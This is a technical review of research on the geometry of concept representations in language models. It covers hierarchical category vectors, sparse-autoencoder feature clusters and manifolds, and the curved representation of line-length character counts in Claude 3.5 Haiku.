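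*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* mistakenly gives the blegg vector as the sum of the vectors for a, b and c, whereas the definition of Park and colleagues requires their average. With the sum, the blegg vector has a dot product of 1 with the lant vector and a squared length of 3, so its dot product with the difference between lant and blegg is −2, not 0. Using the average makes both numbers 1/3 and the difference exactly perpendicular to the blegg vector, so the example's conclusion still holds.

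Gemma 2B has about 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02, so the argument should still hold approximately. Golechha and colleagues say the inner products between category vectors would have to be clearly smaller than this chance level to count as evidence.

### Shuffled vectors and split word lists

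Kiho Park, first author on the original paper, replied to *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a shorter post with the same experiments. Park agreed that the first version of the paper had lacked baselines and pointed to a second version that included them.

He also disputed the result for emotions. The critics had plotted the words for joy without estimating a vector for joy. When he estimated both vectors from their word lists, joy and sadness had a cosine of 0.22, about ten times the chance level. The plot's caption described sadness as orthogonal to the difference between sadness and joy, but the cosine between them was 0.68.

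The theory predicts that sadness words have a dot product of zero with the vector for joy, as furniture words do, and that the opposition between joy and sadness appears only along the difference between their vectors. The critics had expected the two vectors to point in opposite directions because joy and sadness are opposites. The positive cosine between them would be expected if both contain a shared vector for emotion.

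The baselines test different things. In one, Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosines moved far from 0. This shows that the predicted right angle is not automatic for any two vectors in a high-dimensional space, which is unsurprising. If two category vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, their difference has a cosine of −0.71 with the one subtracted, because the difference contains that vector with a minus sign. The baseline is not relevant to the blegg example, where the child's words belong to the parent's list.

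Shuffling the token vectors tests this case because it keeps the WordNet word lists nested but makes their contents arbitrary. With shuffled vectors, the difference between the child and parent vectors was still perpendicular to the parent vector, so the critics were right that nested word lists produce this orthogonality on their own.

The reason is simple when the category vectors are averages, which Park and colleagues use as an approximation to their estimates. Suppose the shuffled token vectors are all perpendicular and have squared length $d$, and that the parent has $N$ words, $n$ of which belong to the child. The parent's average then has squared length $d/N$. Its dot product with the child's average comes only from the $n$ shared words, and it equals

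$$\frac{n \cdot d}{N \cdot n} = \frac{d}{N}.$$

The two values are the same, so subtracting the parent from the child leaves nothing along the parent.

Park and colleagues broke the nesting by estimating each category from its own random 70% of words. The orthogonality disappeared for shuffled vectors, but the cosines stayed close to 0 for the original vectors. We can estimate the expected size of the effect with the same calculation. The dot product of the two averages remains $d/N$ on average, but the parent's squared length rises to $d/(0.7N)$ because fewer words go into its average. The cosine becomes about −0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.14 when it has five times as many. These values are consistent with the cosine of −0.2 that Park and colleagues call far from negligible in a space of this size.

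The original vectors avoid this error if the words in a category share a large common component. Leaving out some of the words then hardly changes the average or its length. The child's words must also lie about as far along the parent's vector as the parent's other words. If WordNet's mammals were consistently more animal-like than its fish, the difference between mammal and animal would not be perpendicular to animal.

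The split test supports the claims that words in a category share a direction and that the category's subcategories sit at a similar distance along it. Neither claim holds for nonsense categories. The held-out words also support the first claim, since those from shuffled categories had zero dot product with the estimated vector. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers an explanation for the shared direction by deriving the geometry from the statistics of text.

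The simplex has no comparable support. The plots that show animal categories as triangles and tetrahedra use vectors estimated from all the words they display. A reader commenting on the critics' article made the same point about the plot of animals against mammals, arguing that the mammals had to end up in the upper right corner because they had helped to determine both axes.

In his reply, Park defended the polytopes as a consequence of giving category vectors a length, and said that the words of each category should gather at the corners, though in practice they scatter a little. A fair test of the simplex would check whether held-out words gather at the corners more closely than words from a nonsense category. Park and colleagues tested held-out words one category at a time, which shows only that a word has the expected value along its own category's vector.

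### Language families

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used the causal inner product to look for hierarchical structure among languages in Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They studied four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). For each of the 28 pairs of languages, they collected words that are translations of each other and averaged the differences between their token vectors.

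The four Germanic languages formed a shape like a tetrahedron, which was roughly orthogonal to the direction for the Germanic family. More closely related languages were closer together, so the tetrahedron was not regular.

Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening alone can make high-dimensional vectors nearly orthogonal, so they examine which pairs of directions deviate from orthogonality. Most contrasts with no language in common were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions followed known relationships between the languages. For example, the contrast between Italian and Portuguese also separated French from Spanish texts to some degree. Random vectors would not produce this pattern of deviations. The differences between translated words also aligned with their average direction much better than random word differences did, with each pair left out of the average used to test it.

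These controls support the directions and the similarities between languages. They don't test the tetrahedron, which any four vectors in general position would form. The right angle with the family direction may also be an artifact, because a family's word list includes the words of its languages, and nested lists give right angles even for shuffled vectors. Marinov and colleagues don't compare the tetrahedron with one for an invented family or estimate the family and its languages from separate samples of words. The uneven distances between languages are therefore stronger evidence about the model than the tetrahedron is.

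### Hierarchies inside the model

Whitening with the unembedding matrix works only for the final layer, and Park and colleagues call the geometry of the inner layers an open question. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) examined those layers in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, using a method that doesn't involve whitening and can handle names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth".

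For a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", they fitted a linear map from the activation at "Osaka" in an intermediate layer to the model's representation of "Japan" in a later one. They fitted a separate map for each level of the hierarchy in each of five domains: locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. Inverting a map gives a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". To classify a new child, they chose the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's activation.

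They kept only cases the model could answer correctly in a multiple-choice test, and they split each domain into separate branches for fitting and testing. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, along with those for two simpler methods, a linear classifier and the average activation of a parent's children.

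| Domain | Correct parent: linear map | Correct parent: classifier | Correct parent: average | Answer changed by steering: linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 55% | 41% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 36% | 29% | 35% |
| People | 89% | 63% | 47% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 72% | 35% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 55% | 44% | 57% |

The classifier had an advantage because its training data included some of the test data. In the steering test, Sakata and colleagues subtracted the direction for a child's real parent from the child's activation and added the direction for another parent. They counted the edit as a success if the other parent became more probable than the real one. The edit changed the model's answer for the town of Silvassa from "India" to "Japan", but it failed to change LeBron James from a basketball player to a tennis player. Some errors also depended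 on the level. The maps correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans but then placed the cetaceans among the fish.

They report that information about hierarchy occupies about 150 to 250 dimensions in models with roughly 3,000 to 5,000. Each domain uses its own subspace, but the arrangement within it is similar across domains.

High-dimensional geometry alone can't explain the study's success on unseen branches, since an invented hierarchy would give no basis for predicting the parents of new names. The steering results also go further than the calculations of Park and colleagues, because the changes pass through the remaining layers of a running model. But the study doesn't measure whether the difference between child and parent is orthogonal to the parent, or whether siblings form a simplex, so it supports the claim that models encode hierarchies linearly but doesn't confirm the shape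 that the theory predicts.

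## Clusters among the features found by sparse autoencoders

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet before they looked at any vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from activations alone, yet its entries for related things still tend to point in similar directions. These clusters are hard to reconcile with the toy-model polytopes, because features that point in similar directions interfere strongly.

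### Feature splitting

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. Many entries came in families that grew with the size of the dictionary, a pattern they call feature splitting.

One example is base64, a code that writes computer files as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 entries had one entry for base64, active on all tokens of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 entries had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that decode to readable text. The dictionary with 16,384 entries had many more. At least some of these splits reflect real differences in which tokens come next. The digit entry, for instance, predicts another digit much less strongly than the letter entry does, because the tokenizer would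 have merged two neighbouring digits into one token.

Entries can both split and merge from one dictionary to the next larger one, so the families don't form a neat tree. Bricken and colleagues pooled the directions from three dictionaries and plotted them with UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a plane and keeps neighbours together as far as possible. The entries for base64 and for Arabic script formed tight clusters, so entries with similar meanings have small angles between them.

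*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied SAEs to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model. Neighbouring features often shared a topic without representing the same kind of thing. The neighbours of a Golden Gate Bridge feature included features for Alcatraz Island, the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake and the film *Vertigo*. The neighbours of an inner conflict feature included features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances and the phrase "catch-22".

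### The conflict with low interference

If two features have unit directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8, then in the toy model, activating one at full strength produces a reading of 0.8 for the other, even though the other is absent. A bias that removed this false reading would also remove most of the feature's true reading, as with neighbouring days on the offset ring. A network with thousands of dimensions also has room to avoid such overlaps, because random directions in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

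Bricken and colleagues suggest that the overlaps do little harm because related features have similar effects. For example, several features may be active on full stops in different contexts, but all of them should predict a space followed by a capital letter, so partly confusing two of them would hardly change the model's prediction. The toy model's loss doesn't account for this because it scores the value of each feature separately. The toy model experiments with correlated features also covered only correlations in whether features are active, not in how strongly. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the toy theory misses an important part of the problem.

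One conjecture is that the model has a large set of "true features", many of them packed closely together, and that a small dictionary summarises each group with one entry. But the model may instead have a few basic features that the SAE combines. Suppose base64, digits and letters have perpendicular directions $a$, $b$ and $c$ of length 1. To rebuild $a + b$, an SAE can use two entries with coefficients that sum to 2, or a single combined entry with a coefficient of 1.41, which the sparsity penalty favours. The entries for $a + b$ and $a + c$ then have a cosine of 0.5, although the model's own directions are perpendicular. Researchers have trained a second SAE on the directions in an SAE's dictionary and found that it broke them down into simpler parts, which fits the second explanation.

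Feature splitting can't decide between the two accounts, because both predict that larger dictionaries contain more specific entries with similar directions.

### Three scales of structure

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Yuxiao Li and colleagues searched for structure at three scales among the directions in public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms. Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern form one if the step from Austria to Vienna is the same vector as the step from Switzerland to Bern. If the steps are parallel but differ in length, the four points form a trapezoid. Parallelograms alone would be consistent with the toy model, because the corners of two perpendicular digons form a square. But the toy model with independent features doesn't predict that a step stands for one relation, such as "capital of".

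Li and colleagues computed the difference between every pair of SAE directions and clustered the differences, but found mostly noise. They then examined the model's activations for word pairs with known relations. In the earliest layer, the main direction of variation among the differences corresponded to word length, which distorts the example containing "Switzerland" because that word is much longer than the others. They removed such distractions by using linear discriminant analysis to keep only the directions that best separate the relations, which made the parallelograms and trapezoids much clearer.

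This is weak evidence about SAE features. The clear shapes came from activations, not from dictionary entries, and the method used the relation labels to choose its directions. With enough dimensions, this could make even arbitrary groups of word pairs cluster. A stronger test would choose the directions using some word pairs and check them on others, or repeat the analysis with shuffled labels, but the paper reports neither.

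The middle scale has better controls. Li and colleagues asked whether entries that are active in the same documents also have similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which of about 16,000 entries in layer 12 were active in each block. Of the five measures of association they compared, the phi coefficient matched the geometry best:

$$\phi = \frac{p_{11}\,p_{00} - p_{10}\,p_{01}}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}.$$

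Here $p_{11}$ is the share of blocks in which both entries are active, $p_{00}$ the share in which neither is, $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ the shares in which only the first or only the second is, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the total shares in which the first and the second are active. If two entries are each active in 10% of blocks, both would be active in 1% of blocks by chance, and phi would be 0. If both are active in 5% of blocks, phi is 0.44.

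They then grouped the entries by phi, without using the directions. With two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for chats and parliamentary debates and one for scientific papers. In a two-dimensional plot of the directions, each group appeared to occupy its own region.

Two tests supported this impression. The groups matched a separate clustering by cosine similarity 954 standard deviations better than they matched the same clustering with shuffled labels. A classifier trained to predict an entry's group from its direction beat classifiers trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

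These numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is, because chance results vary very little with so many entries. For example, if two ways of dividing 16,384 entries into equal halves agreed on 64% of them, the agreement would be about 950 standard deviations from chance by the same kind of measure. The groups may therefore match the geometry only moderately well.

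Co-occurrence in a block also differs from correlation in the toy model, where correlated features are active in the same input, the equivalent of a single token. Two entries can be active in the same 256 tokens without ever being active on the same token. An entry for opening brackets in code and one for closing brackets would have a high phi, but in the toy model they would be mutually exclusive features, and so candidates for a digon.

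At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured the variance of the whole cloud of directions along each of its principal components. In a toy network that stores all its features as digons, the variance is the same in every dimension. In Gemma, it fell roughly as a power of the component's rank, with an exponent of −0.47 in layer 12 and about −0.25 in layers 0 and 24. By this trend, the directions in layer 12 have about nine times as much variance along the first component as along the hundredth, whereas for random directions the two would be almost equal. They also report that the cloud is most strongly clustered in the middle layers, but this claim is unclear because they describe their clustering measure as lower there while defining it so that higher values mean more clustering.

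Li and colleagues say they have not explained why any of this structure forms.

### One object cut into many entries

Some clusters may come from the SAE itself. If the model represents a concept as a curve or surface, a dictionary of straight directions has to approximate it piece by piece.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points on a circle. Larger SAEs spread more entries around the circle and reached a slightly lower loss, mainly because of the sparsity penalty. Reconstructing a point takes a coefficient of 1 if an entry points straight at it, but coefficients that add up to more than 1 if it lies between two entries. The table gives the average sum for exact reconstruction with evenly spaced entries.

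| Entries around the circle | Cosine between neighbouring entries | Average sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 1.01 |

Twenty-four entries look like a tight family of related features, but the data contain a single two-dimensional object. If an SAE keeps adding entries to common objects like this one, it may have too few left for rare features. Michaud and colleagues model this as an allocation problem. They assume that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to $1/i^{1+\alpha}$ and that the loss on a feature falls as $1/n^{\beta}$ when it receives $n$ entries. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features the SAE discovers grows in proportion to the number of entries $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

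$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, doubling the dictionary would add only about 62% more features. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million entries found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. They estimate $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from how quickly activation frequencies fall across the entries of public SAEs, but their formula gives a negative $\alpha$ for the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74. Their best evidence against the problem comes from synthetic objects whose intensity varied from one input to the next. For these objects, the loss stopped improving at about two entries per dimension, or four for a circle. The weekday ring of Engels and colleagues also varies in intensity, so an SAE may not need many entries for it.

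Michaud and colleagues also measured the cosine between each entry and its nearest neighbour in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The values were much higher than for random directions, but few were close to 1. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 entries had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In the SAE they examined, these neighbours were all dead, meaning they never activated across more than 250 million tokens. Tiling as dense as the 24 entries on the circle therefore seems rare in these SAEs, but looser tiling is still possible.

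Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curved object. In compact capture, a small, fixed group of entries spans the object's subspace, and the SAE uses the whole group for every point. In shattering, each entry covers its own part of the object, and entries for different parts are almost never active together. In dilution, many partly redundant entries overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole object. All three occurred in synthetic data with 48 known objects, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. SAEs that could use about four entries per input came closest to compact capture, while those limited to fewer shattered the objects and those allowed more diluted them.

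In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues collected activations for concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, age and colour, and examined them with five kinds of SAE. For each concept, they repeatedly added the SAE entry that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of entries passed the number of dimensions of the object, which is about where it would level off if the SAE captured the object compactly. They concluded that real SAEs dilute these objects. For calendar years, some entries were active every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others tracked the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account by Goodfire, the company behind the study, describes a temperature scale with an entry for cold weather at one end and an entry for extreme heat at the other. A researcher who looked at these entries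 separately would count two features on one scale.

High cosines are not a reliable way to find such groups. Entries that span an object's subspace can be perpendicular to one another, and entries that cover distant parts of it can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group entries by when they are active. They fit an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, in which $s_i$ is +1 if entry $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't:

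$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

$h_i$ accounts for how often an entry is active on its own, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two entries after accounting for all the others. Entries that capture an object together have positive links, while those that shatter it have negative links because they exclude each other. When tested on the three best entries for each of colours, days and temperature, these links separated the concepts clearly, but cosine similarity did not. The method also found a group of entries that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

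A comparison of nine entries is a small test, and Engels and colleagues got the opposite result. They found the calendar rings by clustering entries by cosine similarity, but found nothing of interest when they grouped them by how often the entries were active together. Their measure of joint activity, Jaccard similarity, is zero for entries that exclude each other, so it would miss a shattered ring. The Ising model gives such entries a strong negative link. Bhalla and colleagues call their own method a workaround, because many entries respond to more than one thing, which makes the links less clear.

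### Overlap without an autoencoder

SAEs can't account for all of the overlap. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compares directions in Llama models with human judgements without using an SAE. In the paper's survey, 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on scales such as beautiful to ugly and soft to hard. For each of the 32 scales they analysed, Kozlowski and Boutyline collected the model's average activations for ten pairs of antonyms and averaged the differences to get a direction, or axis.

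The positions of the 360 words along these axes correlated with the human ratings, with coefficients from just above 0.3 to more than 0.8. Two axes tended to have a high cosine similarity when people rated words similarly on the corresponding scales. The first three principal components explained more than 45% of the variation among the 32 axes in the model with 3 billion parameters and more than 33% in the one with 70 billion. They would explain at most about 9% if all the axes were perpendicular.

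They also tested whether the overlap affects what the model does. They asked the model whether it associated a word such as "piano" more with one end of a scale or the other, and steered the model by adding the axis for a different scale to the activation at that word. The answers shifted in proportion to the cosine between the two axes, so steering a word towards "beautiful" could also make the model associate it more with "soft". Both this effect and the effect of steering on the intended scale were much smaller in the larger model.

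The steering results show that the overlap matters for the model's behaviour, but they don't settle whether the model's basic features overlap. The ugly-to-beautiful and cruel-to-kind axes probably both contain a general contrast between bad and good. Even if that contrast and the more specific ones had mutually perpendicular directions, the two axes would still have a positive cosine, and adding one would still affect ratings on the other. Feature splitting has the same ambiguity, but here the researchers constructed the directions themselves.

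### Whether superposition needs a new theory

Li and colleagues cite Jake Mendel, among others, for the idea that SAE directions hold more structure. Mendel argued in 2024 that the positions of feature vectors carry information that the superposition hypothesis doesn't describe.

Mendel imagines an SAE that reconstructs the activations perfectly and whose features all have exact descriptions in words. Someone given only the descriptions could build a copy of the activation space by assigning each feature a random direction, nearly perpendicular to the others. Mendel thinks this copy would be less useful to a model than the original, because it would lose the calendar order of the weekdays and the closeness of related features. Sharing the SAE's dictionary, like sharing the model's weights, would preserve this structure without explaining it. He therefore thinks superposition does not explain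 everything important about the activation space.

He considers three possible outcomes. There may be no general theory, only a separate explanation for each ring or cluster. A theory of how features are arranged may supplement superposition. Or a new theory may replace superposition, which he considers quite likely. He illustrates this last possibility with an imagined space in which the distance between two sentences reflects how much their meanings differ. A sentence about blue boats would lie close to sentences about boats and to sentences about blue things. An SAE could find interpretable clusters in such a space even if the model did not compute with separate features, so finding them would not prove that superposition is the right description.

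One commenter who strongly agreed with Mendel raised a possible objection. The correlations between all pairs of features determine the arrangement up to a rotation of the whole space, so someone could say that the weekday ring is "just" a pattern of correlations. Another commenter, who also largely agreed, thought Mendel had conceded too much by allowing an account based on superposition to specify the correlations at all, because the full set is nearly equivalent to the directions themselves. The full set is also no simpler, since an SAE with 16,384 entries for Gemma 2 2B has about 134 million pairs of entries but only about 38 million numbers in its dictionary. The objection would be stronger if "correlations" meant how often features are active together in text, and if one could predict the cosines from that.

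The commenter who raised the objection took the superposition hypothesis to claim that only the total interference on each feature matters, not which features cause it. The commenter considered this version largely refuted, and the ordered ring and the clusters do contradict it. They don't contradict the more basic claim that sparse features can share dimensions.

I think the evidence favours a supplement over a replacement, though not by much. The toy model already arranges features differently when they occur together. Prieto and colleagues also obtained clusters of related words from a small autoencoder trained on real text, without giving up the idea of superposition. Bhalla and colleagues extend the linear hypothesis by letting each active concept contribute a point on its own curve or surface, instead of a multiple of a fixed direction:

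$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i).$$

Here $S$ is the small set of active concepts, $m_i$ is a point on concept $i$'s surface, and $f_i$ places that point in activation space. If every surface is a straight ray, the formula reduces to the linear hypothesis. Superposition still occurs whenever the subspaces of all the surfaces together need more dimensions than the layer has. The formula allows for rings and scales, but it doesn't predict which shape a concept takes or explain why features for code and mathematics should lie in the same region.

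Mendel's least hopeful outcome, in which each case needs its own explanation, also remains possible. Engels and colleagues found clear rings in Mistral 7B only for days and months. Bhalla and colleagues found many more curved objects in Llama 3.1 8B, but mostly by starting with concepts they expected to vary continuously, so we can't infer from their results how common such objects are.

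## Counting characters in a line: a curve in a few dimensions

Weekdays have only seven values, and the arcs between them on the ring seem to be mostly empty, so a quantity with many closely spaced values is a better test of whether language models use curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, represents the number of characters since the last line break.

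Many emails, court rulings and source files have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where the lines end. The model receives only tokens, not their character counts. In the study's main example, the limit is 50 characters, and the current line, which ends in "also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which with its space would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct prediction is a line break. If the sentence were about tin, the word "tin" would fit, bringing the line to 46 characters. The prediction therefore depends on the current line's character count, the line width and the length of the next word.

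Gurnee and colleagues built a larger test set by removing the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapping it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

### The curve and the ten features that cover it

A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the activations vary with the count along more than one direction. When the researchers averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA, they needed six components to capture 95% of the variance. In the first three components, the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix.

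They also used a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that learns one dictionary for several layers at once. Ten of the features tracked the character count. Each was active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges widened at higher counts. At most counts, two features were active. These ten features alone reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions. The dictionary split one curve into several features, as SAEs often do, but dictionaries of different sizes split it in much the same places.

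Attention heads build this curve. They copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head scores every earlier token by taking the dot product of a query vector computed from the current token and a key vector computed from the earlier one. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to average information from the earlier tokens.

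In Haiku's first layer, five heads estimate the count roughly from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and adjust for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output varies almost along a straight line, but the lines point in different directions, so the sum of the outputs is curved. These five heads predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reached 0.97.

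### How the model compares the count with the line width

At a line-break token, a second curve, the width curve, represents the length of the line that the token ends. To detect that the current line is about to end, the model has to compare a point on the count curve with a point on the width curve.

This comparison wouldn't work if the character count and the line width were each stored along a single direction. The attention score would then be the product of the two numbers, which is a poor measure of their difference. A count of 42 and a width of 50 would give 2,100 with eight characters left, while a count of 30 and a width of 80 would give 2,400 with fifty left.

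On a circle, it can measure the difference directly. Suppose count $i$ sits at $(\cos\omega i, \sin\omega i)$ and width $k$ at $(\cos\omega k, \sin\omega k)$. If the head rotates the count by the angle $\omega\varepsilon$ before taking the dot product, the score is

$$\cos\big(\omega(k - i - \varepsilon)\big),$$

which is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width.

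Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that do something similar with the six-dimensional curve, and called them boundary heads. They trained one probe for each character count and one for each line width, and compared the probes' directions. In the activations, each count's direction was closest to the direction for the equal width, but the cosine reached only about 0.25. Multiplying by a boundary head's query and key matrices aligned each count with a slightly larger width, with a cosine of about 1. A random head from the same layer produced almost no such structure.

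The boundary head with the smallest offset can't distinguish all the counts of remaining characters on its own, because it gives similar outputs for 5 and 17. Two other heads in the same layer have different offsets. The output of one varies most between 5 and 15 remaining characters, and the output of the other between 10 and 20. The sum of the three outputs follows a curve on which the counts are evenly spaced, and two dimensions hold 92% of the variance of this sum.

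The model's late layers represent the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, the boundary derived from average activations separated line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Testing the account by intervention

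Gurnee and colleagues removed the count subspace from the activations at one early layer and compared this with removing a random subspace of the same size. Removing the count subspace raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. This kind of experiment could mislead in a model with superposition, since unrelated features may share the subspace. Gurnee and colleagues consider this less of a concern here because the character count is active on nearly every token, which leaves little room for other features in its dimensions.

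Removing a subspace shows that it holds the count, but not that the position on the curve determines the prediction. So they also edited the aluminum example, subtracting the average activation for the true count of 42 and adding the average for another count, at three neighbouring early layers and the last two tokens. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. The same kind of edit to the representation of the number of characters remaining also worked.

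A third experiment changed the text instead of the activations. Some of the counting heads attend from one line break to the previous one, but in listings of code changes they attend to the marker "@@" instead. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it as well, and the model no longer favoured a line break. Of 180 two-character strings the researchers then tried, most only moderately changed the probability of a line break, originally 0.79. The few that reduced it sharply were mostly code delimiters, and strings that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to have larger effects. This experiment supports the role of the heads more than the shape of the curve.

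Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested the shape more directly in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's line breaks missed the correct width by an average of 13.5 characters. Three components accounted for 96.8% of the variance of the average activations in layer 5. Removing them sharply increased the error at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

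They then trained the model in two ways. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced the error to 4.6. The other method only pulled the layer-5 activations towards an ideal helix, without training on the model's output, and reduced it to 7.3.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Fit of activations to an ideal helix ($R^2$) | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
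| Trained only towards the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

The helix therefore matters, but the model with the best helix did not have the lowest error. Copying the helix part of either trained model's activations into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. Most of the improvement must have come from changes outside the helix's three dimensions, so an untidy helix is probably not the main reason for Llama's errors.

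### Why the curve ripples

The model could tell 150 counts apart by giving each its own perpendicular direction, but that would take 150 dimensions and ignore that confusing 42 with 120 does far more harm than confusing 42 with 43. A better arrangement would give neighbouring counts similar directions and distant counts perpendicular ones. Gurnee and colleagues show that compressing such an arrangement into a few dimensions produces ripples.

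In Haiku, the cosine between the vectors for two counts is high when the counts are close, negative when they are further apart, and positive again when they are further still. The researchers call this pattern ringing, by analogy with the oscillations around a sharp peak in signal processing.

To explain it, they place the values on a circle, so that the desired similarity depends only on the distance between two values. The similarity profile is then a sum of waves plus a constant. The constant takes one dimension and each wave takes two. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps the strongest waves, which for a smooth peak are the slowest ones. A few slow waves can't add up to a narrow peak that is flat at zero everywhere else. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) likewise finds the slowest waves in the top principal components of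 word vectors.

For a very narrow peak, the waves have nearly equal weights. With $q$ waves and a distance corresponding to the angle $\theta$, the cosine is then

$$s(\theta) = \frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta + \dots + 2\cos q\theta}{1 + 2q}.$$

If 150 counts go around the circle once, the formula gives these values:

| Counts apart | 3 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 7 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
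| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 0.54 | 0 | −0.23 |
| 45 | 0.13 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| 60 | −0.21 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 75 | −0.33 | 0.20 | −0.14 |

The column for three dimensions describes an offset ring like that of the weekdays, with a third of the squared length in the shared part. Each further pair of dimensions makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart and adds ripples further away. Across Haiku's first four layers, the peak likewise becomes narrower as the ripples become stronger.

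Character counts don't wrap around at the end of a line, and Haiku represents high counts less precisely than low ones. Even so, waves explained at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible.

### A simulation of ordered points

The wave argument finds the best compression by formula. To test whether ripples also appear when points move under forces, Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. The points had a fixed circular order, and each attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. They settled into a rippled curve, and their similarities showed two rings on each side of the peak.

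Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions made the curve bend and ring more. In three dimensions, it looked like the seam of a baseball. The researchers note that earlier work found curves of this form for colours, dates of the year and the years of the twentieth century.

The force formula in the paper's appendix doesn't quite match this description. The attraction between neighbours $d$ places apart is proportional to $1 - (d-1)/2$, which is zero at three places and negative beyond that, so neighbours four to six places apart would repel each other. The formula may contain a slip.

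In both the simulation and the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, there are too few dimensions for the directions to avoid overlapping, and the arrangement depends on which overlaps are harmful. When features are uniform, nothing in the toy model favors keeping particular ones together, so they form separate small shapes. The simulation does favor this, and it produces one connected curve.

The curve also packs far more points into its space. Six dimensions would hold 16 features arranged as square antiprisms, the most crowded of the toy shapes, but they hold 100 points in the simulation and 150 counts in Haiku. By the formula for the smallest possible overlap, 150 unit vectors in six dimensions have a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.40. Ordering the counts can't lower this minimum, but it can place the largest overlaps between neighbouring counts. The idealised curves in the table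 have the minimum total squared overlap for their dimension, as any tight frame does, and differ from the toy polytopes only in how they distribute it.

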